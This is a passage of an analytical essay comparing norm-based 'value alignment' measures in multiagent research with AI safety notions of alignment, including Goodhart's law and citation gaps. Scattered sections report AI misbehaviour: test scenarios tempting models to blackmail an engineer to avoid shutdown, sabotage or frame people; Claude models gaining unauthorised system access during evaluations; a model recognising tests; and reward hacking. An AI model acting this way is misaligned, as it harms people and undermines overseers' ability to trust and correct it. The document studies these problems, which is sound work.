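A degree of alignment measures conflicts between a norm and somebody's values. The others affect it only if the simulation includes them.

Ajmeri and colleagues also want measures that show whether people comply because they have internalised a norm or because they fear sanctions. If everyone in two towns pays the same taxes, in one out of conviction and in the other for fear of audits, the towns have identical final states and therefore the same degree of alignment. Yet only the second would lose its revenue if the audit office closed. A designer could calculate the degree with and without audits and treat the difference as the part that depends on enforcement, but this requires agents with motives, which Montes and Sierra's taxpayers lack. Ajmeri and colleagues also say that the field lacks measures of how far norms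 promote values, but they don't cite Sierra and colleagues or Montes and Sierra, who proposed such measures.

The paper proposes two tipping points. At the first, a shift in values forces a change of norms, for example when people lose confidence that an organisation can keep them safe and stop following its rules. At the second, a norm becomes so widely accepted that it changes what people value. Nobody has yet formalised these thresholds, and the paper is a research agenda without experiments.

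The second kind of tipping point raises a problem for any degree of alignment. Suppose a smoking ban scores −0.2 by the residents' values when it starts and 0.6 by the values they hold ten years later. Using the later values favours any norm that wins people over, including by indoctrination, while using the earlier ones can block reforms that people would come to welcome. A designer can report both scores with their dates, but has to choose which one to use when deciding whether to adopt the norm.

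### When the number becomes a target

Ajmeri and colleagues suggest that organisations and agents include measures of misalignment in the objectives they optimise. Searching for the norm system with the highest degree of alignment already does something similar. Both risk running into Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse this with a simple equation:

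M = G + ξ

M is the measure, G is the true goal, and ξ is the discrepancy between them, which is mostly assumed to be independent of G. The question is whether M and G still rise together among the options with the highest M. If their correlation there falls to zero, further optimisation is useless, and if it turns negative, further optimisation does harm. The outcome depends on how common large discrepancies are. When discrepancies follow a normal distribution, very large ones are extremely rare. When they follow a power law with a thicker tail than G's, the options with the highest M tend to be those with the largest discrepancies.

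Their approximate rules give the following limits on how selective one can safely be:

| Correlation of measure and goal across all options | Normal discrepancies | Power-law discrepancies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Best 1 in 8 | Best 1 in 2 |
| 0.99 | Best 1 in 50 billion | Best 1 in 7 |

Montes and Sierra's search begins with 100 random norm systems. Even picking the best of these requires a correlation of about 0.95 between the semantics function and the true goal if the discrepancies between them are normally distributed, and 0.99995 if they follow a power law. Measuring this correlation would require knowing the true goal, so a designer cannot easily check which case applies.

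The independence assumption is also doubtful for norms. In the tax model, the rule that raised the fairness score also hurt honest agents. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to measures and discrepancies that are not independent.

Stopping the search early limits how far the program can exploit flaws in the formula. Montes and Sierra's search ends once a norm system scores above 0.9, a cutoff they introduced for speed. Another precaution is to check the selected norm system against measures that the search did not use.

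Officials can exploit a formula too. Sierra and colleagues formally pose a question for future work about how to find the subset of agents best aligned with a given set of norms. An authority judged by its degree of alignment could use the answer to exclude people who disagree with its rules, raising its score without improving any rule.

The measure can also change what people want. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a couple on holiday who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners with friends to meet the daily step counts on their fitness trackers. Nguyen argues that people's values are often rich and subtle, and that simplified, quantified versions can replace them because they are easier to reason with and to justify to others. A city that publishes its equality score every year may come to care more about the Gini index than about whether poor residents can take part in city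 life. Its norms would then look well aligned partly because its values had changed to match the score.

### Which assumptions can go

Better modelling can relax the assumptions about behaviour and fixed values. Designers can replace equal probabilities with estimates, simulate agents who respond to norms, and recalculate the degree as values change. They can also add neglected features, including history, to the description of a state, and treat rights as limits on the search. These changes take data and computing time, and no list of features will be complete, but the degree of alignment remains the same kind of quantity.

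No model can establish whether the designer, or anyone else, is entitled to define fairness. Measuring the degree of alignment with fairness requires some definition of it, but that definition does not have to come from the designer.

Giving every state a number assumes that any two states can be compared, and averaging those numbers also assumes how the gaps between states compare. Scoring each value separately still assumes that any two states can be compared on that value. The Gini index and the Palma ratio rank the two firms in opposite orders, and one might reasonably say that neither firm is more equal than the other, but that they are not exactly as equal as each other either.

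A designer who accepts this can calculate the degree with every reasonable formula and call one norm better only if it scores higher under all of them. Each norm then gets a range of numbers, and some norms can't be ranked against each other, such as the steady norm and the risky one. Many comparisons would still hold, such as the one between the best tax rules for equality and having no taxes.

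## What "value alignment" means in AI safety research

In AI safety research, which studies how to keep capable AI systems from causing serious harm, "value alignment" usually describes an agent, whereas a degree of alignment describes a norm and takes the agents' behaviour as given. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. They remark that Serramia and colleagues' definition, which concerns the choice of norms, "seems far removed from the others".

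### Machines that are unsure what people want

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues gave a formal definition of the value alignment problem in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They were worried about machines that pursue the wrong objective. For example, a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by repeatedly dumping and cleaning up the same dirt.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models alignment as a game between a human and a robot. After each move, both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are their actions, and θ describes what the human cares about. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities by watching the human. The robot does not take on the human's desires as its own. For example, if it learns that its owner wants coffee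 in the morning, it should not want coffee itself.

In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts out thinking that every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips. The robot would infer that θ is above 0.5, guess 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, for a total of 47.84. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. The human loses 0.04 in the first round but gains 3.2 in the second by teaching the robot. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people never give up reward to teach the robot.

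Stuart Russell, a co-author of that paper, builds a general proposal on it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The second principle gives the machine a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. Going ahead is worth −2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the owner knows which case is true and can stop the plan, letting the owner decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. A robot that was certain of its plan's value would gain nothing by asking, which is why Russell objects to machines with fixed objectives. A capable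 enough machine with a fixed objective would be expected to acquire resources and resist interference.

Russell leaves open how a machine should act when its choices affect people with different preferences. Lera-Leri and colleagues address this problem with their consensus formula.

### Trying to do what someone wants

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a shorter definition in 2018, saying that an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Carroll (2018) quotes this definition in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, noting that the field had no agreed definition but that this one had gained some traction. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano called this property "intent alignment".

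The definition concerns an AI's motives, not its competence. An assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its user wants apples is still aligned. This separates the problem of giving an AI good aims from that of making it well informed. But the two can be hard to tell apart, because an AI that is badly wrong about what its user wants may behave just like one pursuing something else.

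What a person wants can also mean several things. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets, and finds difficulties with each:

| Aligned with | The agent does | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | A program told to maximise its score in a boat race circled for points and never finished |
| Expressed intentions | What I intend it to do | I may be misinformed or intend harm |
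| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour shows I prefer | Addicts choose what harms them, and deprived people may learn to want too little |
| Informed preferences | What I would want if rational and informed | A rational, informed person can still want to hurt others |
| Interests | What is objectively best for me | Stealing may be in my interest |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | People disagree, and somebody has to choose |

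Gabriel prefers the last, because moral principles can combine a person's instructions with limits on what the agent may do for that person. This option is also the closest to the degree of alignment, which likewise starts from a value that a person or society has defined.

Gabriel doubts that researchers can solve the technical problem first and then add whatever values they like. Reinforcement learning maximises total reward, so it probably fits moral theories that maximise good outcomes better than theories based on rights. The degree of alignment has a similar bias.

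### Training a model to follow a written statement

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that misalignment in AI arises entirely because the robot lacks information, since people who could write down the correct reward could program it in. Language models have made this doubtful. The AI company Anthropic has written a constitution, a long statement of how its Claude models should behave, but it still has to find training that makes a model follow it.

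Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested several kinds of training on older Claude models. The tests were fictional situations that tempted a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. In one of them, a model that is about to be shut down learns that the engineer responsible is having an affair. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4:

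| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Average misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of refusing similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the model explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More of these | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The last row matters most. Its advice examples resemble the tests much less than the other examples do, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only comments on it. The model trained on them also did best on a broader automated audit. Training on close copies of the tests lowered the scores on those tests without reducing misalignment on the audit, so it mostly made the problem harder to detect.

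Kutasov and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem and cannot rule out harmful behaviour that their tests do not cover. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the effects of most of the obvious training data did not carry over.

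### Five points of comparison

| | Research on norms | AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
| What is aligned | A norm or norm system | A trained model or other AI system |
| With what | A stated value, such as equality | Usually what an operator or user wants |
| Where the values come from | A designer, a survey, or people's choices and judgements | Instructions, human behaviour, or a developer's written statement |
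| The failure researchers fear | A rule with bad results | A capable system that pursues something else |
| What counts as evidence | Simulated outcomes or ratings of actions | Behavioural tests, audits and inspection of the model's internals |

The third row shows the least difference. Both fields use written statements, and both infer values from behaviour. But a designer who gives equality a weight of 0.6 knows that the program will use 0.6, while a developer who writes a document has to test how it affected the model. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the models' specification, a text that describes how they should behave, before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values if their specifications differed.

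A recent example of the failure in the fourth row comes from Anthropic's tests. On 30 July 2026 the company reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, after a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor security and partly to the models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". A better rule against breaking into computers would not have helped, since the existing rule was clear enough.

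The last row follows from the first, because one can simulate a tax code whose text is known, but nobody wrote down a trained model's dispositions. Researchers have to infer them, and Lindsey expects this to become harder to do from a model's answers and written reasoning alone. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason to look at the internal activations directly.

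### An agent that complies only while watched

Suppose the two agents with ten coins start in Even, a norm forbids grabbing, and one agent would grab three coins in the first round that inspectors didn't watch. If the inspectors watch every round, the agent never grabs, so the society stays in Even and the ban scores 1 for equality. If they miss the last round, the agent grabs the coins, the society ends in Uneven, and the score is 0.4.

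A designer who estimated the agents' behaviour from inspected rounds would simulate two honest agents and report a degree of alignment of 1. Montes and Sierra's tax model includes evaders only because its designers added them.

The number can also stay high after the cheating has happened. If 199 people own 50 coins each and one agent has quietly accumulated 500, the society still scores 0.91 for equality. Averages over a population are not sensitive to a single dangerous member, which is the case that worries AI safety researchers.

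On Christiano's definition, the agent is misaligned with the inspectors from the start, even if they never look away. A behavioural test alone cannot distinguish an honest agent from one that behaves well only because it recognises the test. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 per cent on Anthropic's tests for misalignment, and how researchers then found that the model could tell when it was being tested.

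Whether the agent is aligned also depends on whose wishes count. If its owner told it to take coins whenever it could get away with it, it is aligned with its owner.

### A faithful assistant under a bad rule

Suppose the society starts in Uneven, where one person has eight coins and the other has two, and each person has an AI assistant that handles payments exactly as its user wishes. A rule makes everyone pay one coin into a fund and returns the money in proportion to what each person has left. The richer person ends up with 8.75 coins and the poorer one with 1.25, so the score for equality falls from 0.4 to 0.25.

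Both assistants are intent-aligned. They file the payments on time, hide nothing and let their users overrule them. The harm comes from the rule, not from anything the assistants are trying to do. The degree of alignment reflects this harm, and it would be the same if clerks replaced the assistants.

Gabriel's sixth target does not help much here either. An assistant that cared about equality could refuse to file the payment, but its user would then presumably be penalised and the rule would remain. It could tell its user what the rule does, or argue for repeal.

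Some safety training encourages roughly this. Kutasov and colleagues got their best examples of a model refusing temptation by instructing it to stay within established rules, argue openly against any it found unjust, and leave the final decision to people. This seems sensible for a system that nobody fully understands. But the better such training works, the more the results depend on the rules themselves. For example, if a tax is regressive, a million assistants that reliably obey the tax rules will collect it more efficiently than people would.

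### Scores and driving tests

The two uses of "value alignment" are most alike in how they measure alignment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Chen, Wen and Kirchner score each method by how much it closes the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. By the same measure, Montes and Sierra's best tax rules close about 92 per cent of the gap between the score with no taxes, 0.34, and perfect equality.

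The average in *Teaching Claude Why* has the same weakness as Sierra and colleagues' degree of alignment. It counts blackmail, sabotage and framing equally, however often each situation might arise in use, much as their formula counts all paths equally. The tests also measure only failures, so a model that never deceives anyone gets a perfect score on deception whether or not it does any good. A norm, by contrast, has to promote a value to score above 0.

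Barez and Torr wrote partly for AI safety researchers, but they score norms specified in advance and distinguish this from work on what agents learn. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' discounted version is closer to the AI safety meaning because it scores a policy.

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) call a robot exactly aligned with a person if its policy is optimal under that person's reward function. They look for a short test, like a driving test, that could check this after the robot has learned its policy. The dissertation *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) points out that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning has no such check.

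Dora, the driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, could test a robot by asking it to choose between the highway and the city centre, and then between the highway and the country road. Any robot that gives efficiency between 0.21 and 2.67 times the weight of sustainability will choose the highway both times, as Dora does. A robot that weights the two equally would therefore pass, but on another map it might accept a detour that takes 1 more unit of time and saves 1.5 units of fuel, which Dora would refuse. As with the blackmail tests, passing is evidence only about choices like those in the test.

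Emil counts time on the road as part of sustainability, but his total for every route is the same as Dora's. His robot is therefore exactly aligned with her by this definition and would pass any test based on routes. Suppose both then come to care twice as much about sustainability. Dora's total becomes 2 × time + 2 × fuel, and Emil's becomes 3 × time + 2 × fuel. They now need different robots, and a designer who had checked only their choices could not have predicted this.

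## Why the two literatures rarely cite each other

Nobody seems to have published a count of citations between multiagent research on values and AI safety research, but reference lists suggest that it is mostly AI safety researchers who neglect the other field. Researchers who study norms cite AI safety work. Serramia and colleagues cite the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and others cite Russell. In their study of train passengers, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite Montes, Sierra and Serramia as well as "The Value Learning Problem", an early AI safety paper by Nate Soares.

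### What the reference lists contain

Citations in the other direction are harder to find. *AI Alignment* (2023), a major survey by Ji and colleagues, lists more than 820 references. None has Montes, Noriega, Osman, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia or Sierra as its first author. The list includes papers from 2024, so Ji and colleagues had time to include the work on norms. They also cite some of its background, including Schwartz's theory of values, the 1951 paper that founded modern deontic logic, and a 2014 paper by Munindar Singh on governing systems of people and software through norms. The survey covers values and norms but not the attempts to measure how well norms align with values.

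An earlier survey of the field has the same gap. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) reports that this data-driven survey, by Kirchner and colleagues, found five clusters in the alignment literature, none of them about norms: agents that learn to act, theoretical foundations, tools such as language models, governance, and value alignment. In the survey, "value alignment" means working out what people prefer and stopping AI systems from acting against it.

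There are exceptions:

- *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024) has Sierra and colleagues' formula paper in its reference list, next to Russell's book on the control of AI.
- *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a paper by Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and others on teaching agents moral values through multi-objective reinforcement learning.
- *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites McKinlay and colleagues' review, which would lead a curious reader to both literatures.

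AI safety papers therefore seem to cite research on norms only rarely, but a handful of reference lists is a small sample, and a proper count might show otherwise.

### A narrow bridge

Barez and Torr brought Sierra and colleagues' formula to an AI safety audience. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, presented their paper in December 2023 at a workshop on AI, moral philosophy and moral psychology at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The paper's 18 references include Sierra and colleagues, Riad and colleagues, and a paper on monitoring whether agents obey norms. They also include standard AI safety papers on reward hacking, power-seeking AI, and corrigibility (accepting correction from people).

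Barez and Torr's paper links the two literatures but carries over little from one to the other. It describes Sierra and colleagues' work as using Markov decision processes, although that work uses the simpler labelled transition systems. It also suggests that future work could apply such methods to the European Values Study. Lera-Leri and colleagues had already done this in 2022, and Serramia and colleagues used the same survey to score norms in 2023, but neither paper is among its 18 references. Later papers that cite Barez and Torr are also hard to find, so their paper seems to have done little to connect the two literatures.

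### Counts from a neighbouring divide

There are larger studies of the split between AI safety and AI ethics, the field concerned with bias, fairness and accountability. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences, mostly on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 6,442 that dealt with safety or ethics. They mapped who had written papers with whom and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field.

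Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' stay inside their own field. These percentages and the figure above fit together exactly if the calculation leaves out everyone whose papers touch on both fields, who make up 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors in the network. The divide among the rest is large, since about half of their collaborations would have stayed inside one field if they had chosen co-authors without regard to field.

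Roytburg and Miller's study is only indirect evidence about research on norms, because it compares safety with ethics and its twelve conferences do not include AAMAS, the main conference on multiagent systems. It also counts co-authors, not citations, although *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes it as an investigation of citation patterns. Researchers often cite people they have never worked with, so two groups can be far apart in a network of co-authors and still cite each other's work.

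Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, come closer to measuring what papers discuss. They had a language model judge how far each of about 3,500 papers on AI safety or AI ethics engages with the other field, and classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged. Although they describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, a paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field. Many papers have no reason to mention it, so the figure probably reflects ordinary specialization more than hostility. Still, they warn that when fields work side by side without engaging, researchers in one can rediscover the other's ideas without citing them, and that warning applies here.

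### Different objects of study

The simplest explanation is that the two fields study different things. A researcher trying to stop a language model from sabotaging its tests gets little help from a score for how well a tax code aligns with a value, and need not cite one.

This would also explain why research on norms cites AI safety more often than the reverse. Most readers know the term "value alignment" from AI safety, so anyone who applies it to norms has to deal with that, and citing Russell is an easy way to do so. AI safety researchers don't have this problem. The exceptions also fit this explanation. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* is about groups, and the paper on moral errors cites work on training an agent, which is closer to its own subject than a method for choosing norms.

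However, the two literatures' subjects overlap more than they used to. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) relates its work to AI safety but designs mechanisms for a whole system of agents. Safety researchers often have a trusted model monitor an untrusted one, which the paper argues is hard to scale when many agents interact without a central authority. It therefore has the agents supervise each other.

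Some definitions of misalignment are also broad enough to cover both fields. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) uses the economists' model of a principal who relies on an agent. Misalignment arises when the agent's objective is badly specified or when one side knows something the other does not. A tax authority that measures fairness with a poor formula and cannot see who is evading has both problems.

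### Logic and learning

Research on norms developed around agents whose beliefs and goals a programmer had written out, while AI safety researchers mostly study systems that learn. Methods for the first kind may be useless for the second. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, describe traditional agents as controllable but limited. An agent built on a language model can produce a decision in any situation, but may not make the same decision when the situation recurs. Asked twice to book flights to a conference, it might book a return after the last session the first time, and one on the morning of the last day the second time because that flight was on sale.

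This contrast explains the lack of citations less well for research on values than for the rest of the field. Researchers can calculate the degree of alignment for any agents they can simulate, however those agents work. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues train neural networks and use inverse reinforcement learning, as many AI safety researchers do. Ji and colleagues' survey also includes work that uses logic, such as a book on programming machine ethics and a paper on formally verifying the ethical properties of multiagent systems.

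### Separate conferences

Botti (2025) writes in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* that three meetings on agents merged into the AAMAS conference in 2002. The field has its own journal and two professional societies. Many of its papers on value alignment appear at AAMAS or in the proceedings of workshops on norms and on value engineering.

AI safety researchers read different sources. Ji and colleagues cite at least a dozen posts from the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work. They evidently looked beyond journals and major conferences, but in places where multiagent researchers seldom publish.

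The barrier is not very high, though. Ji and colleagues also cite a paper on social preferences from the 2020 AAMAS proceedings. The same proceedings include Serramia and colleagues' method for choosing norms from a ranking of values, about 360 pages later. Whoever found the first paper presumably either missed the second or thought it irrelevant. If they thought it irrelevant, the explanation is again that the fields study different things.

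### European money

European public programmes have paid for much of the recent work on values in multiagent systems. The best documented project is VALAWAI ("Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence"). The European Innovation Council's *VALAWAI* page lists an EU contribution of €3,926,432. Spain's national research council, CSIC, coordinates the project, and Carles Sierra is the European Innovation Council's contact for it.

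The EIC Pathfinder, which funds early-stage research, paid for VALAWAI through a call named "Awareness Inside", and this shaped the project. According to *Value-aware AI for human moral decisions*, a page in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, VALAWAI set out to build a toolbox for social media, social robots and medical protocols. The toolbox was to be based on the global neuronal workspace, a model of consciousness from neuroscience, and on a theory of moral decision-making from psychology.

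CORDIS's *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence* reports the results up to March 2025:

- **Measurement:** a set of measures for value awareness, one of which is the value alignment of normative systems.
- **Social media:** evidence that the moral values people express separate the viewpoints in online debate about immigration more finely.
- **Robots:** a dialogue system that lets a robot use what it sees, which the researchers describe through six conversations.
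- **Medicine:** methods for judging how well single actions and whole treatment protocols align with values, which the hospital study is meant to support.

Most of these are components and pilots, and none yet shows that a value-aware system treats people better in ordinary use. The project has also made the degree of alignment easier to calculate. CORDIS lists a software library for this, which CSIC registered in December 2024.

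Other programmes have supported overlapping groups of researchers. The Hybrid Intelligence Centre, a ten-year Dutch programme on combining human and machine intelligence, has funded work on inferring people's values. TAILOR was an EU network of research centres for trustworthy AI. Spain has paid for national projects on value-awareness engineering, including work by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues. Many of these researchers meet at VALE, a workshop on value engineering that began in 2023 alongside the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The workshop's proceedings include the published design of the hospital study.

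Funding of this kind probably affects whom researchers meet. VALAWAI brought Sierra's group together with neuroscientists, psychologists and roboticists, and its joint events with other Pathfinder projects included a conference session and an art and science gathering at the Venice Biennale. Barez belongs to a different network, and lists affiliations with the RAND Corporation, the Future of Life Institute and a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk.

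There is no direct evidence that funding affects citations. Roytburg and Miller attribute part of the divide between safety and ethics to separate funding streams, but they analysed co-authorship, not grants. Researchers with a grant on awareness can still read about AI risk, and VALAWAI's publications include a chapter on it by Noriega and Pompeu Casanovas.

### Reinventing the wheel

Since language models became good enough to act as agents, some multiagent researchers have complained that newcomers ignore their work. Botti argues that "agentic AI" and "multiagentic AI" are mostly new names for agents and multiagent systems. Researchers had defined both by the mid-1990s, and in 1996 a standards body began issuing protocols for messages between agents. Botti fears that people building on language models will repeat decades of work on negotiation, trust and norms.

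Dignum and Dignum share this worry and list ten ideas from multiagent research that agentic AI could use. They judge that agentic AI largely lacks six of them, including norms and institutions, and has the other four only in rudimentary form.

In one of their examples, you want to avoid a visitor, so your software agent asks the host's agent whether it knows when the visitor will arrive. You do not want the host's agent to ask the visitor on your behalf and explain why. Classical message languages have one type of message for asking what an agent already knows and another for asking it to find out. A request in plain English can blur the two. But you could add "don't ask the visitor", and a current model would probably comply, though this isn't guaranteed.

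Dignum and Dignum partly blame their own community, which they write "has failed to communicate and leverage their own work". Direct replies from AI safety researchers are hard to find. The closest is a comparison by Bădică and colleagues, who argue that the handling of norms has changed fundamentally, from logical formulas to prompts and training. On this view, the newcomers are building something different, because a sentence that a model interprets needs different tools than a formula does.

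That reply is right about how designers write norms down, but someone still has to detect violations, decide on sanctions and settle conflicts between norms. Dignum and Dignum's list is also quickly going out of date. They describe voting as unused in agentic AI, but in 2026 Niranjani and colleagues had language-model agents propose rules and vote on them. Some researchers also read both literatures. Chowdhury and colleagues, for example, review work on norms from both multiagent systems and language processing.

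Language models cannot be the original cause of the gap, because norms were already missing from the five clusters that Kirchner and colleagues published in 2022, before ChatGPT. The complaints by Botti and by Dignum and Dignum are also aimed at agent builders in general, and safety researchers are only a small part of that group.

Language models may narrow the gap between the two literatures, because safety researchers now have to think about many agents at once. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) notes that "alignment" has different meanings in different communities, and calls on alignment and multiagent researchers to develop a common framework. But in the same year, Zeng and colleagues found that few studies had addressed value alignment in groups of language-model agents.

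The difference in what the two fields study seems the strongest of these explanations, and separate conferences and funders probably reinforce it. If so, safety researchers will probably cite work on norms more often as they turn from single models to groups of models. Counting citations over the next few years could test this.

### What each side has missed

AI safety researchers have had less to draw on when agents must follow a group's rules. Wynn and colleagues write that the alignment literature has largely overlooked the ability to learn a community's norms. A safety researcher who wants agents to supervise each other also has to choose a penalty, and Fornara and colleagues had already compared fines with damage to reputation for software institutions. A researcher who doesn't know about that comparison may have to repeat it by experiment.

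Research on norms has not adopted red-teaming, the AI safety practice of attacking one's own system before trusting it. Suppose the two agents sharing ten coins start in Even, and a rule says that anyone whose partner reports them for grabbing must hand over three coins. If both report honestly, nobody grabs, the society stays in Even and the rule scores 1 for equality. If one agent files a single false report, it ends up with eight coins and the score falls to 0.4, which a designer who simulates only honest reports will never see.

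*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* treats such abuse as part of the design problem. It reports that language models trained on narrowly harmful data also learn to exploit enforcement mechanisms strategically. The evaders in Montes and Sierra's tax model never look for loopholes, but searches for the best-aligned norms could borrow from this work by adding an agent that looks for ways to profit from each candidate rule.
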